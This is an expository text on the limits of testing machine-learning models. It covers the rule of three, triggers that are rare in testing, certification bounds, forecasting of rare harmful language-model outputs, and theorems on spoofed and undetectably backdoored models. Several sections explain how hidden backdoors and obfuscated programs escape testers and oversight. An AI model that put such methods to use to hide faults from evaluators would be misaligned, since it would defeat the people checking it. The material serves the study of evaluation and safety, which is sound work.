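The fourth premise is that the test has enough examples to reveal the failures that matter. It can be false even when the test examples are fresh, match deployment and go through the finished product. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for a score on 10,000 examples, which is narrow enough for comparing leaf classifiers but too wide for a developer who needs to know whether a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one user in 50,000.

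### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes m independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)^m

A tester who has seen m passes and no failures can rule out any p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. At 95% confidence, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the largest p still possible satisfies (1 − p)^m = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^m is almost exactly e^(−pm), which gives pm = ln 20, or very nearly 3. The failure rate could therefore be as high as about

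p = 3/m

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day if people use the model 100 million times a day. The model may also never fail, but 10,000 tests can't distinguish between the two cases.

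If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6 in 10,000. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. A developer who finds a failure, fixes it and reruns the same tests until they all pass can't use these limits, because those tests have influenced the model.

By the same rule, about 3/p tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate p. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a tester needs about three billion clean runs for a target of one failure in a billion runs.

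They reduce this number by proving part of a program's behaviour from its code. If a proof covers everything except a region that inputs fall into with probability w, the tester needs to sample only inside that region, and the number of runs is multiplied by w. In their example, a proof covers 99.43% of inputs to a small monitoring program, so w is 0.0057 and the one-in-a-billion target would take about 17 million runs. But their tool handles programs that use whole numbers, and neural networks mostly use fractional ones.

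When a failure affects only one kind of input, m is the number of test examples of that kind. The wheat company's 1,000 photographs might include only four of a new strain of rust. If the model got all four right, the exact formula would still allow a failure rate as high as 53% on that strain. Getting all four wrong would lower its overall score by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

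Many benchmarks score a single answer to each question, or count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so they don't show whether a model would get the question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

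The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. When one success in several tries was enough, the same five solved every family, so they could answer the questions but not reliably.

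*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of families, since 0.978^16 is about 0.70. If it had always failed a few families and always passed the rest, it would have passed about 97.8%. The actual figure is closer to 97.8% than to 70%, so its errors must be concentrated in particular questions. People whose work often involves those questions will see many more failures than the average suggests, and most other people will see fewer.

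Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models fail at everyday questions in general. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores.

A model that is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks with many steps, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. At 97% per step, a model would fail a 23-step task slightly more than half the time if its errors were independent and it never corrected them.

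### Triggers that are rare in testing

The rule of three limits the failure rate in deployment only if failures are as common there as in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes what can happen when they are not. The paper assumes that a model fails when its input has a certain feature, the trigger, which has probability e in testing and d in deployment. For example, a developer may test a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow, then sell it in a region where it snows on most days.

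Let L be the difference between the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. Srivastava proves that any estimate of deployment risk from m random tests has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least

(dL/4) × (1 − e)^m

The argument compares two models.

1. A safe model and an unsafe model give identical outputs except on inputs with the trigger. In deployment, their average losses differ by at least dL.
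2. With probability (1 − e)^m, none of the m test inputs contains the trigger. The two models then produce the same test results, so the tester makes the same estimate for both.
3. Whatever that estimate is, its error for the safe model and its error for the unsafe model add up to at least dL. Averaged over the two models, the error is at least dL/2. Srivastava's proof uses a rougher count at this step and gets dL/4.
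4. Multiplying by the probability that the trigger never appears gives the bound. The error for the worse of the two models is at least as large as the average.

Suppose that the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 and in 20% of deployment inputs, and that the unsafe model always fails on it and never fails otherwise. Then e is 0.0001, d is 0.2 and L is 1. For 1,000 tests the bound is

(0.2/4) × 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.05 × 0.905 ≈ 0.045

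or 4.5 percentage points. That is an average over many possible tests, and a typical test would mislead the tester by more. About 90% of the time, all 1,000 inputs would lack the trigger and the unsafe model would pass every test. By the rule of three, the tester would put its failure rate at no more than 0.3%. That is correct for inputs like the test inputs, but in deployment the model would fail 20% of the time.

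The tester would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. Encountering it would reveal the failure but not how often it will occur, because the test data don't include how much it snows where the customers live.

The bound describes a worst case, in which the unsafe model shows no sign of its fault until the trigger appears. A real car that can't cope with snow might also drive a little worse in heavy rain, and a careful tester could notice that.

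### Testers who choose their questions

A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can go and find some. For testers who may choose each question in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound:

(eL/4) × (1 − me)

With the same numbers this is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. The proof scatters the trigger at random over the possible inputs, so every question has the same chance e of hitting it, however the tester chooses. A trigger scattered this way is, on average, just as rare in deployment, so the bound contains e where the earlier one had d. The proof does not rule out that a clever tester could find a failure that will be common in use.

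Srivastava restores the large gap by adding a cryptographic assumption. Each input contains two strings of bits, and the trigger is present if a secret function turns one string into the other. Someone with the right key can put the trigger into every deployment input, while a tester without the key or any way to compute the function has practically no chance of producing it. This describes a deliberately hidden backdoor well, but not a failure triggered by natural conditions such as snow.

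### Certificates for every input

A tester who knew the correct answer to every input and chose the most revealing inputs might do better. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) calculates how many examples even this tester would need to establish that a model is right on every possible input.

Let H be the class of models that the tester can't rule out in advance, and let f* be the correct function. A set of labelled examples is an input-output certificate for f* in H if every model in H that gets those examples right also gets every other input right.

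The size of the smallest certificate depends heavily on H. Suppose the model must reject the whole numbers from 1 to 500 and accept those from 501 to 1,000. If H contains only rules with a single cut-off, two examples are enough, because a model that rejects 500 and accepts 501 must have the right cut-off. If H also contains every rule that follows the correct cut-off with one exception, the tester must check all 1,000 numbers, because the exception could be at any number left unchecked.

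If N wrong models err on non-overlapping sets of inputs, each test example can expose at most one of them, so exposing all N requires at least N examples.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that a tiny increase in a model's size can create an enormous number of such exceptions. They start with threshold circuits, which are networks of gates. Each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level, and 0 otherwise. The construction has four steps.

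1. Take a circuit with at least two layers of gates that computes f* from n yes/no inputs. Choose t of those inputs, which together have 2^t possible patterns.
2. For one of the patterns, add a gate that switches on only when the chosen inputs match it.
3. Connect the new gate to the output gate with a weight large enough to override everything else. The circuit now gives the same answer to every matching input, and one can choose that answer to be wrong for at least half of them. On all other inputs the circuit works as before.
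4. Repeat this for every pattern. The result is 2^t wrong circuits, each one gate larger than the original. No input matches two patterns, so no two of the circuits err on the same input.

If s gates can compute f* and H includes circuits with s + 1 gates, a certificate therefore needs at least 2^t examples. Since t can be as large as n, the certificate may have to include every possible input. For some functions, a small certificate is enough when H allows only s gates, but allowing one more gate makes even the smallest certificate exponentially large.

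The argument also works for an idealised version of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Transformers use components called attention heads to combine information from different positions in the input. One extra head in the last layer can check whether t chosen positions match a pattern. The construction also adds six numbers to the list that the model keeps for each position, four to record whether the position matches and two to carry the result to the output. The bound is again 2^t.

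For example, a model that checks addition takes two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and should accept only if the sum is right. Two threshold gates can do this. One detects a proposed sum that is too large, and the output gate accepts if that gate is off and the sum is not too small. Adding a third gate can make the circuit accept any proposed sum when the first number has one particular value. There are 2^n possible values, so there are 2^n such wrong circuits, and no two of them err on the same input. A certificate needs a separate example to rule out each one, so for 30-bit numbers it needs at least 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, examples.

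### Why average error is cheaper to certify

Each of those faulty circuits for 30-bit addition is wrong on fewer than one input in a billion. By the theorem, it takes a very large number of test examples to certify that a model is right on every input, or on all but a small number of them. Certifying a fixed average error, such as 1%, still takes relatively few.

To certify an average error of at most ε, the tester has to rule out only those models that err on more than a share ε of inputs. At least one input must then expose a share ε or more of the models still to be ruled out. Choosing such an input every time removes all of them after roughly

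ln|H| / ε

examples, where |H| is the number of models in the class. For the circuits and transformers in the paper, this grows only polynomially with n. A tester with one finished model who will accept a 5% risk of being misled can use the rule of three instead, and 300 random examples without a failure are enough for a limit of 1%.

A model with a low error rate can still get a huge number of inputs wrong. The 30-bit task has 2^91 possible inputs, so a 1% error rate means about 2.5 × 10^25 errors. This hardly matters for a leaf classifier, because growers will only send in a tiny, fairly ordinary sample of the possible photographs. It matters much more for software that checks passwords or payments, because an attacker who finds one input the software gets wrong can use it as often as they like.

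### Trained models with separate errors

The faulty circuits were built deliberately, and ordinary training might never produce anything like them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained 150 transformers to recognise correct sums at each of three number sizes (8, 10 and 12 bits). During training they also gave the models the intermediate steps, such as the carries.

Each model had to pass two checks without error, one on training data and one on validation data, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For every pair, the model had to accept the correct sum and reject every version of it with one bit changed. The researchers then tested the models on a quarter of all possible pairs, which they had kept out of training and validation.

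| Length of the numbers | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models made the same mistake. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models had errors that didn't overlap. Someone who already knew where the errors were could expose all ten 10-bit models with ten examples, but a tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 for a 95% chance of catching them all. That is nearly 96% of the 3,145,728 examples in the held-out set. The number is so high because at least one model must have erred on just one example.

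Most of the errors involved the correct sum or a change to one of its three highest bits. At 10 bits, testing only these cut the number of examples per pair from 12 to 4 and still covered about 90% of the cases where any model erred. At 12 bits, it covered 80%, and one faulty model made no errors in the smaller set, so testing only that set could not have caught it.

By most standards these are excellent models. The median faulty model at 10 bits made five mistakes in more than three million examples. The rule of three would also have shown that a model could pass the test and still make these mistakes. After 20,000 pairs without an error, it still allows errors on up to 0.015% of pairs, and five mistakes affect at most 0.002%.

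The experiment is good evidence that separately trained models can pass the same demanding checks and still be wrong in different places, but much weaker evidence that training produces the exponential number of faulty models in the theorem. Catching ten models with separate errors takes only ten test examples, and the experiment doesn't show whether thousands more training runs would keep producing new errors or start repeating old ones. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis raise the possibility that training favours some models in a way that makes certification easier than in the worst case.

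### Forecasting rare behaviours from a small test

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. A tester can therefore learn more from a question the model passed by measuring how close it came to failing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. It defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly generated answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most questions have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The highest elicitation probability is likely to rise as people ask more questions.

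The method has three steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every question in the test. The tester can generate many answers to each question and count the bad ones, or calculate the probability of a particular bad answer directly from the model's output probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
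3. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment. For 100,000 questions, that is the top 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For a broad family of distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high level falls in a nearly straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume the scores come from this family, then check their forecasts against data.

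For example, suppose that 1 question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. As the number of questions grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight-line forecast assumes that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. This gives a probability of 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the top question in 10,000 and about 2% for the top question in 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would probably have shown no failures.

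Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 questions had an elicitation probability of 0.003%, the chance of at least one bad answer would be about 95%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk.

They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to generate 100,000 questions for each. They used a small set of questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set, then compared the forecast with the true value. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72%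 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the alternative is often a test that finds no failures and gives no forecast. The evidence is weaker for realistic harms than these percentages suggest. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers per question and looked for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most effective question would elicit the harmful information more than half the time. This version takes a lot of computation, since testing 10,000 questions with 100 answers each means generating a million answers.

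Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose a harmful option, such as one that increased the model's power, under thousands of different sets of instructions. The predicted maximum probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

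The method assumes that the test questions and the deployment questions come from the same distribution and differ only in number, so Srivastava's bound for random tests still applies. If a model behaves perfectly until a trigger appears, a test without the trigger contains no near misses, and the fitted line is the same as for a safe model. The forecasts work best for failures that become gradually more likely from one question to the next. Even for these failures, Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas popular models answer billions of questions.

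They suggest taking the test questions from past use or a small trial release, which makes the assumption more plausible. It would still fail if attackers adapted their questions to the model's answers, or if users found new uses for the model after release. A developer can reduce this problem by continuing to measure elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast as the questions change.

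## Why a model's code may not reveal whether it generalises

Besides running a model on examples, a tester who has its code and parameters could study them to try to work out what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. If this always worked, a buyer could check a seller's claims without collecting new data.

In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022) proved that, if certain assumptions from cryptography are true, a dishonest trainer can hide a model's failure to generalise from a tester who has its code and training data. The trainer can produce a program that is right about all its training data but no better than a coin toss overall, and the tester cannot feasibly tell it from one that is always right. The researchers call this spoofing, after the practice of making an email look as if it came from a trusted sender.

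### A drug trial that outsiders can't repeat

In their main example, a pharmaceutical company runs a large study of two drugs, A and B, for a disease that depends on many genes. It publishes the results with a model that recommends one of the drugs for each patient. The model fits the study's data perfectly, so doctors start to use it. But the company has built it to give the wrong recommendation to a particular group of future patients, and hopes to sell them a new drug, C, when their treatment fails.

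A second trial would reveal the model's fault, but running one is too difficult. An outside tester therefore has only the program and the study's data. Testing the program on the study's patients won't reveal the fault, because the company made sure the program is right about all of them. The tester can only try to find the fault by reading the code.

In the formal version, a function f gives the correct answer, 0 or 1, for every valid input. The trainer receives m random valid inputs with their correct answers and produces a program, f̂. The tester receives the same m examples and the code of f̂. The tester can also check whether any input is valid, but cannot feasibly produce a valid input that isn't among the examples, much as a shopkeeper can recognise a banknote but can't print one.

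### Strong and weak spoofing

An algorithm is efficient, in the sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The trainer's algorithm strongly spoofs f if it is efficient and four conditions hold:

1. f̂ is right on all m training examples.
2. With probability 1/2, f̂ is right on every valid input.
3. With probability 1/2, f̂ is right on exactly half of the valid inputs.
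4. No efficient algorithm that receives the training examples and f̂ can determine which of these two cases holds with accuracy greater than 2/3.

In practice, a dishonest trainer would always deliver the bad program, but the definition has the trainer toss a coin so that the tester has a definite question to answer. A tester who ignored the code and guessed would be right half the time. The 2/3 threshold is chosen for convenience, since the proof works for any fixed accuracy above 1/2.

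Weak spoofing limits the tester's computing time more tightly. For a fixed number c and inputs of length n, the trainer's algorithm c-weakly spoofs f if no tester whose running time is at most proportional to n^c can reliably tell the two cases apart. The trainer's algorithm may take longer but must still be efficient. The accuracy of f̂ only has to approach 100% in the good case and 50% in the bad case as n grows, and the probability of each case only has to approach 1/2. Each tester has to fail for infinitely many values of n, but may succeed for others.

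In strong spoofing, a single training algorithm defeats every efficient tester. Weak spoofing requires the tester's time limit to be set first, so a tester who later gets a faster computer or spends longer may be able to find the fault.

### Three ideas from cryptography

One-way functions, which also underlie the limits on reusing a test set, are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The usual candidate is multiplying two very large primes, which takes an instant, while recovering the primes from their product seems infeasible for ordinary computers. With one-way functions, valid inputs can be easy to check but hard to produce.

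A signature scheme gives a user a secret key and a matching public key. With the secret key, the user can compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message. Anyone can check the signature using the public key. Signing a new message without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen signatures on many other messages. In a unique signature scheme, every message has exactly one valid signature.

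An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its code is hard to understand, but the program still does the same job without becoming too much slower. Ideally, the rewritten code would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running the program. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, so they use a weaker requirement called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length, take the same number of steps and give the same output on every input, nobody should feasibly be able to tell which of the two an obfuscated copy came from.

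For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. Once both are padded to the same length and running time, their obfuscated copies should look alike. The requirement does not apply to two programs that differ on even one input, so it is not obvious that it could help hide the difference between a program that is always right and one that is wrong half the time.

### How the strong spoof escapes detection

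Moitra and colleagues first design the valid inputs. Each input starts with a random string x, which might be 256 bits long. The public key of a unique signature scheme comes next, along with a long list of hash functions, which turn x into shorter strings called hash values. The input ends with a signature for each hash value. The source of the data has the secret key, so it can produce any number of valid inputs. The trainer and the tester have only the public key, so they can check an input but can't make a new one.

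The correct answer for every valid input is 1. The tester may know this and still be stuck, because the difficulty is in finding another valid input to try. The trainer obfuscates one of two programs:

| Input | Accurate program | Spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | 1 | 1 |
| Any other valid input | 1 | 1 or 0, with 0 for half of all valid inputs |
| Invalid input | rejects it | rejects it |

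The proof that no tester can tell them apart works by contradiction. The numbers below are for 1,000 training examples.

1. Consider the 256 hash functions on the list that have 4,096 possible values each. The training examples use at most 1,000 values of each function, so a new input has at most a 25% chance of sharing a value with one of them. The chance that it does so under all 256 functions is at most 4^−256. There are only 2^256 possible inputs, so the chance that any new input at all does so is at most 2^−256. It is therefore practically certain that every unseen valid input carries a signature that appears in none of the training examples.
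2. Change both programs so that they reject any input with one particular unused hash value under one of the functions. Then do the same for the next unused value, and so on, until both programs reject all the unused values of all 256 functions. This takes at most 256 × 4,096 steps, or about a million, for each program.
3. Both programs now accept only the training examples, and both return 1 for those. They give the same output on every input, so a tester can't tell their obfuscated copies apart.
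4. Suppose that a tester could tell the two original programs apart, answering "accurate" for two thirds of obfuscated copies of the accurate program but only one third of copies of the spoof. This difference has disappeared by the time the two programs coincide. So at least one of the roughly two million steps must change how often the tester answers "accurate", by at least about one in six million. Someone could detect such a small change by running the tester on enough freshly obfuscated copies, and the number of runs needed is still only polynomial.
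5. Let h be the hash value that the programs start to reject at that step. Write a new program, the probe, which behaves like the program before the step except on inputs with hash value h. For those it reads the signature on h and looks at the signature's first bit. It accepts the input if the bit is 1 and rejects it if the bit is 0. One can write the probe without knowing the signature, because every valid input with hash value h contains it.
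6. There is only one valid signature on h, so its first bit is the same in all those inputs. If the bit is 1, the probe gives the same output on every input as the program before the step. If the bit is 0, it matches the program after the step. Indistinguishability obfuscation means that the tester must treat the probe like the program it matches, so the tester's answers reveal the bit. Repeating this for the other bits gives the whole signature.
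7. No training example has the hash value h under this function, so none contains the signature. Whoever ran the procedure has forged it, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. The tester in step 4 therefore can't exist.

The hash functions in a valid input come in every output length from 1 to 256 bits, because the proof has to work for any reasonable number of training examples and would use longer hashes for more examples.

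The argument barely depends on what the spoof does with unseen inputs. Moitra and colleagues note that any two suitably obfuscated programs are indistinguishable if they agree on the training examples. So the theorem covers programs that are wrong only for a small group, like the drug company's model, as well as programs that are wrong half the time.

### How secure the assumptions are

The theorem assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation and unique signatures are both possible, but nobody has proved that either is secure. A proof for signatures would settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. If the two were equal, anyone could forge signatures, since a signature is easy to check. Most researchers believe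 that they differ, but *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the long-running theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, describes a proof as still far out of reach.

Obfuscation has the weaker record. Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that some proposed methods did not work. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) made the most important advance in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, building an obfuscator whose security follows from four assumptions cryptographers had already studied. But Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that a quantum computer could efficiently break one of the assumptions behind such constructions.

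Other researchers have tried to build obfuscators from lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that give rise to problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. According to *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025), all current lattice-based candidates need new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false. These extra assumptions seem to be the main problem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on some lattices with special algebraic structure, but also reports results that strengthen the case for lattices without that structure. There is therefore reasonable evidence that obfuscation can resist ordinary computers, but much less that it can resist quantum ones.

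The security of a known unique signature scheme depends on the difficulty of a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem. Such problems are also used to protect much internet traffic, and a large quantum computer could solve them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect Diffie–Hellman. Even if they do, the theorem would still hold as long as some other unique signature scheme is secure.

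Relying too much on an assumption's age would also be a mistake, because a conjecture can fail after more than 25 years of use. Since 1999, researchers had used the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve a standard logic problem, to derive many other results about hard problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved it in October 2026. The new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result doesn't break the assumptions behind spoofing.

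A trainer who wanted to spoof a real model in this way would also need an obfuscator that can handle one, and nothing close to that exists. PSE, a research programme of the Ethereum Foundation, listed as a goal for 2026 obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits, or about eight characters of text. It described this as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, which discusses an implementation project in the same programme, says truly practical obfuscation is still a long way off.

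### Why the strong form needs an assumption

Proving that strong spoofing is possible without any assumptions would require a breakthrough, because it would also prove that PSPACE is larger than P. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in P, but nobody has proved that it includes anything more.

A tester could describe a computation that goes through every possible input, works out the correct answer from a rule that fits the training data, and counts how often f̂ is right. There are exponentially many inputs, but the computation needs little memory because it can reuse the same space for each one. If P equalled PSPACE, there would also be a fast way to get the result, and the tester could detect any spoof. An unconditional proof of strong spoofing would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE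 differ.

### Giving the trainer more time

Moitra and colleagues avoid this obstacle with a second theorem that concerns weak spoofing and needs no unproven assumptions. For any fixed powers c and c′, an efficient trainer given n^c training examples can c′-weakly spoof a function, which means defeating every tester whose running time is at most proportional to n^c′. The trainer is allowed more time than the tester.

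Here the program is a lookup table that uses the first few bits of an input to find an entry and returns the 0 or 1 stored there. In one version of the construction, with 1,000-bit inputs and 1,000 training examples, the table has 524,288 entries. The training examples reveal the right answers for at most 1,000 of these, or 0.2%. The accurate program has the right answer in almost every entry. The spoof has the right answers in the entries that the examples reveal and random bits in the rest, so it is right about 50.1% of the time.

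The tester can read the whole table. But the construction uses right answers that the trainer can compute and that look random to anyone with only the tester's time. Replacing most of these answers with coin tosses produces a list that also looks random, so the tester can't tell which table is correct.

This theorem doesn't require obfuscation, and the tester faces a different problem. In the strong version, the tester knows the right answers but can't find another valid input. In the weak version, the tester can see the program's answer to any input but doesn't have time to work out whether it is right. The drug trial is more like the weak version, because a tester could easily collect new patients' medical records and see what the model recommends, but would not know which drug would have worked.

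### Two ways to build the table

To build a table that looks random to the tester, the proof uses the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, much like the determinant from school algebra. For the grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for computing determinants of any size, but computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Nobody knows whether a fast method exists for the permanent, so the proof covers both possibilities.

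If a fast method exists, the trainer can use it to count how many of a program's possible random choices lead it to answer 1, which gives the exact probability of that answer. The trainer lists all sufficiently short programs, stops each one at the tester's time limit, and computes what it would predict for each entry of the table. The trainer then chooses the entries so that no program predicts them noticeably better than chance. This is a form of diagonalisation, a technique for constructing something that disagrees with every item on a list.

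If there is no fast method, the trainer looks for a size of grid whose permanents are just too slow for the tester to compute:

1. Start with grids of one number, whose permanent is that number.
2. Increase the size by one. The permanent of the larger grid is a weighted sum of permanents of smaller grids, which the trainer can already compute.
3. Try every sufficiently short program within the tester's time limit and check whether any of them computes permanents of the new size. The permanent satisfies equations that reveal a program with too many mistakes.
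4. If one of the programs works, use it and return to step 2. If none does, stop. The trainer can still compute permanents of this size by combining smaller ones, but the tester can't.

A tester who can't compute a permanent exactly might still guess one of its binary digits fairly well. To prevent this, each entry in the table records whether the number of 1s among digits taken from many permanents is odd or even. Changing any one digit changes the result, so even a small uncertainty about each digit makes the entry almost impossible to guess.

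The 2026 post on VP ≠ VNP describes a new proof that addition and multiplication alone cannot compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. The proof doesn't settle which of the two cases is real because, as Computational Complexity explains, ordinary programs may be much more powerful than calculations restricted to those two operations.

The second theorem avoids cryptographic assumptions, but its proof doesn't cover models of a realistic size. The trainer's list contains only programs of at most ln(ln n) bits, where n is the length of an input. For an input of a million bits, the limit is 2.6 bits, too short for any useful program. To include programs of 100 bits, n would have to be a number with more than 10^43 digits. The theorem is still true, because any given program gets onto the list once n is large enough. A sharper proof might work for shorter inputs, but this one can't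 show that a particular tester would fail on a particular model that somebody could build.

### No formula for every model

Researchers have proposed many formulas that use a neural network's weights to put an upper limit on its error on new data. Some multiply numbers that measure how much each layer can stretch its input. Moitra and colleagues asked whether any quickly computed formula of this kind could track generalisation in every model. Their first theorem rules this out if its assumptions hold. The theorem is about programs in general, but a neural network can carry out any such program if someone sets its weights by hand.

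Suppose that a formula always gives a correct upper limit. For every spoof, which is wrong half the time, the limit must be at least 50%. A tester could therefore answer "accurate" whenever the limit is below 50% and "spoof" otherwise, and would never mistake a spoof for an accurate program. If the formula gave a limit below 50% for a share q of the accurate programs, the tester would be right with probability

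1/2 + q/2

By the definition of strong spoofing, this can't exceed 2/3, so q is at most 1/3. For at least two thirds of the accurate programs, the formula would therefore give an upper limit on the error of 50% or more, when the true error is zero. A formula that sometimes gives a wrong limit could give lower limits for the accurate programs, but it would then give equally low limits for most of the spoofs.

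Even with the theorem, a formula could work well for every model that honest developers train and fail only for deliberately built ones. Supporters of such a formula would need to show this by experiment or prove it from some fact about how those models are trained, and the result would apply only to models trained that way.

### Publishing the weights and the data

The tester in these theorems has the complete program and all the training data, which is more than most outsiders get, so even if a company published both, outsiders might still be unable to confirm that its model generalises. The tests with input-output certificates left open the possibility that reading a model's code would take less work than running it on a huge number of examples, but if the trainer is hostile, reading the code may not help at all.

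*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give a model faults that no efficient test will find.

Publishing the weights and data is still valuable because training data can reveal leakage, contamination and shortcuts, which are common in models from honest developers. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, used images from the same kinds of public sources as earlier researchers when they discovered that COVID-19 models were using the markers on X-rays. The theorems show only that the lack of visible faults doesn't prove that a model will work.

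### How far the results reach

A trainer has to build a spoof on purpose. Moitra and colleagues call the malicious trainer an extreme scenario and hope that companies training large models are not malicious. Their theorems show that some models are infeasible to judge, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Factoring large numbers is hard in general, but anyone can find a factor of an even number. Most models trained in the ordinary way might likewise be fairly easy to judge from their weights, though the theorems offer no evidence for this.

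The inputs in the first theorem are also highly artificial. Patients' records, for example, don't contain digital signatures on their own hash values. A tester can often create a realistic new input by changing an old one in a way that doesn't alter the correct answer, such as darkening a photograph of a leaf. The theorem doesn't apply when this is possible, although tests on altered inputs may still miss some faults.

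In the theorems, the tester has only the finished program and the training examples, but a tester might also get a record of how the program was trained. With a trustworthy record of the trainer's algorithm and its random choices, the tester could rerun the training and see which of the two programs it produced. A trainer who wants to cheat would refuse to provide the record or falsify it, so this works only if someone can verify the record. Some cryptographic proofs aim to let an untrusted owner show that they followed an agreed procedure.

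The tester could instead ignore the supplied program and train another one. This is trivial in the first theorem, because a program that always answers 1 is right about every valid input. The tester would then have an accurate program but still be unable to tell whether the supplied one agrees with it on unseen inputs. That would not matter to a buyer who only needs a working model, but few buyers can afford to train a large model themselves, which is one of the reasons Moitra and colleagues gave for studying the problem. The second theorem assumes the same imbalance by giving the trainer more computing time than the tester.

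Testing on fresh samples exposes both kinds of spoof. A program that is wrong half the time has a 50% chance of passing a test on one fresh example, and less than one chance in a million of passing 20. The tester doesn't need to understand the code or have a powerful computer. Rarer faults take more examples to find. If the drug company's model gave the wrong recommendation to 1% of patients, then by the rule of three a tester would need about 300 new patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong recommendation, and would have to know which drug was better for each patient.

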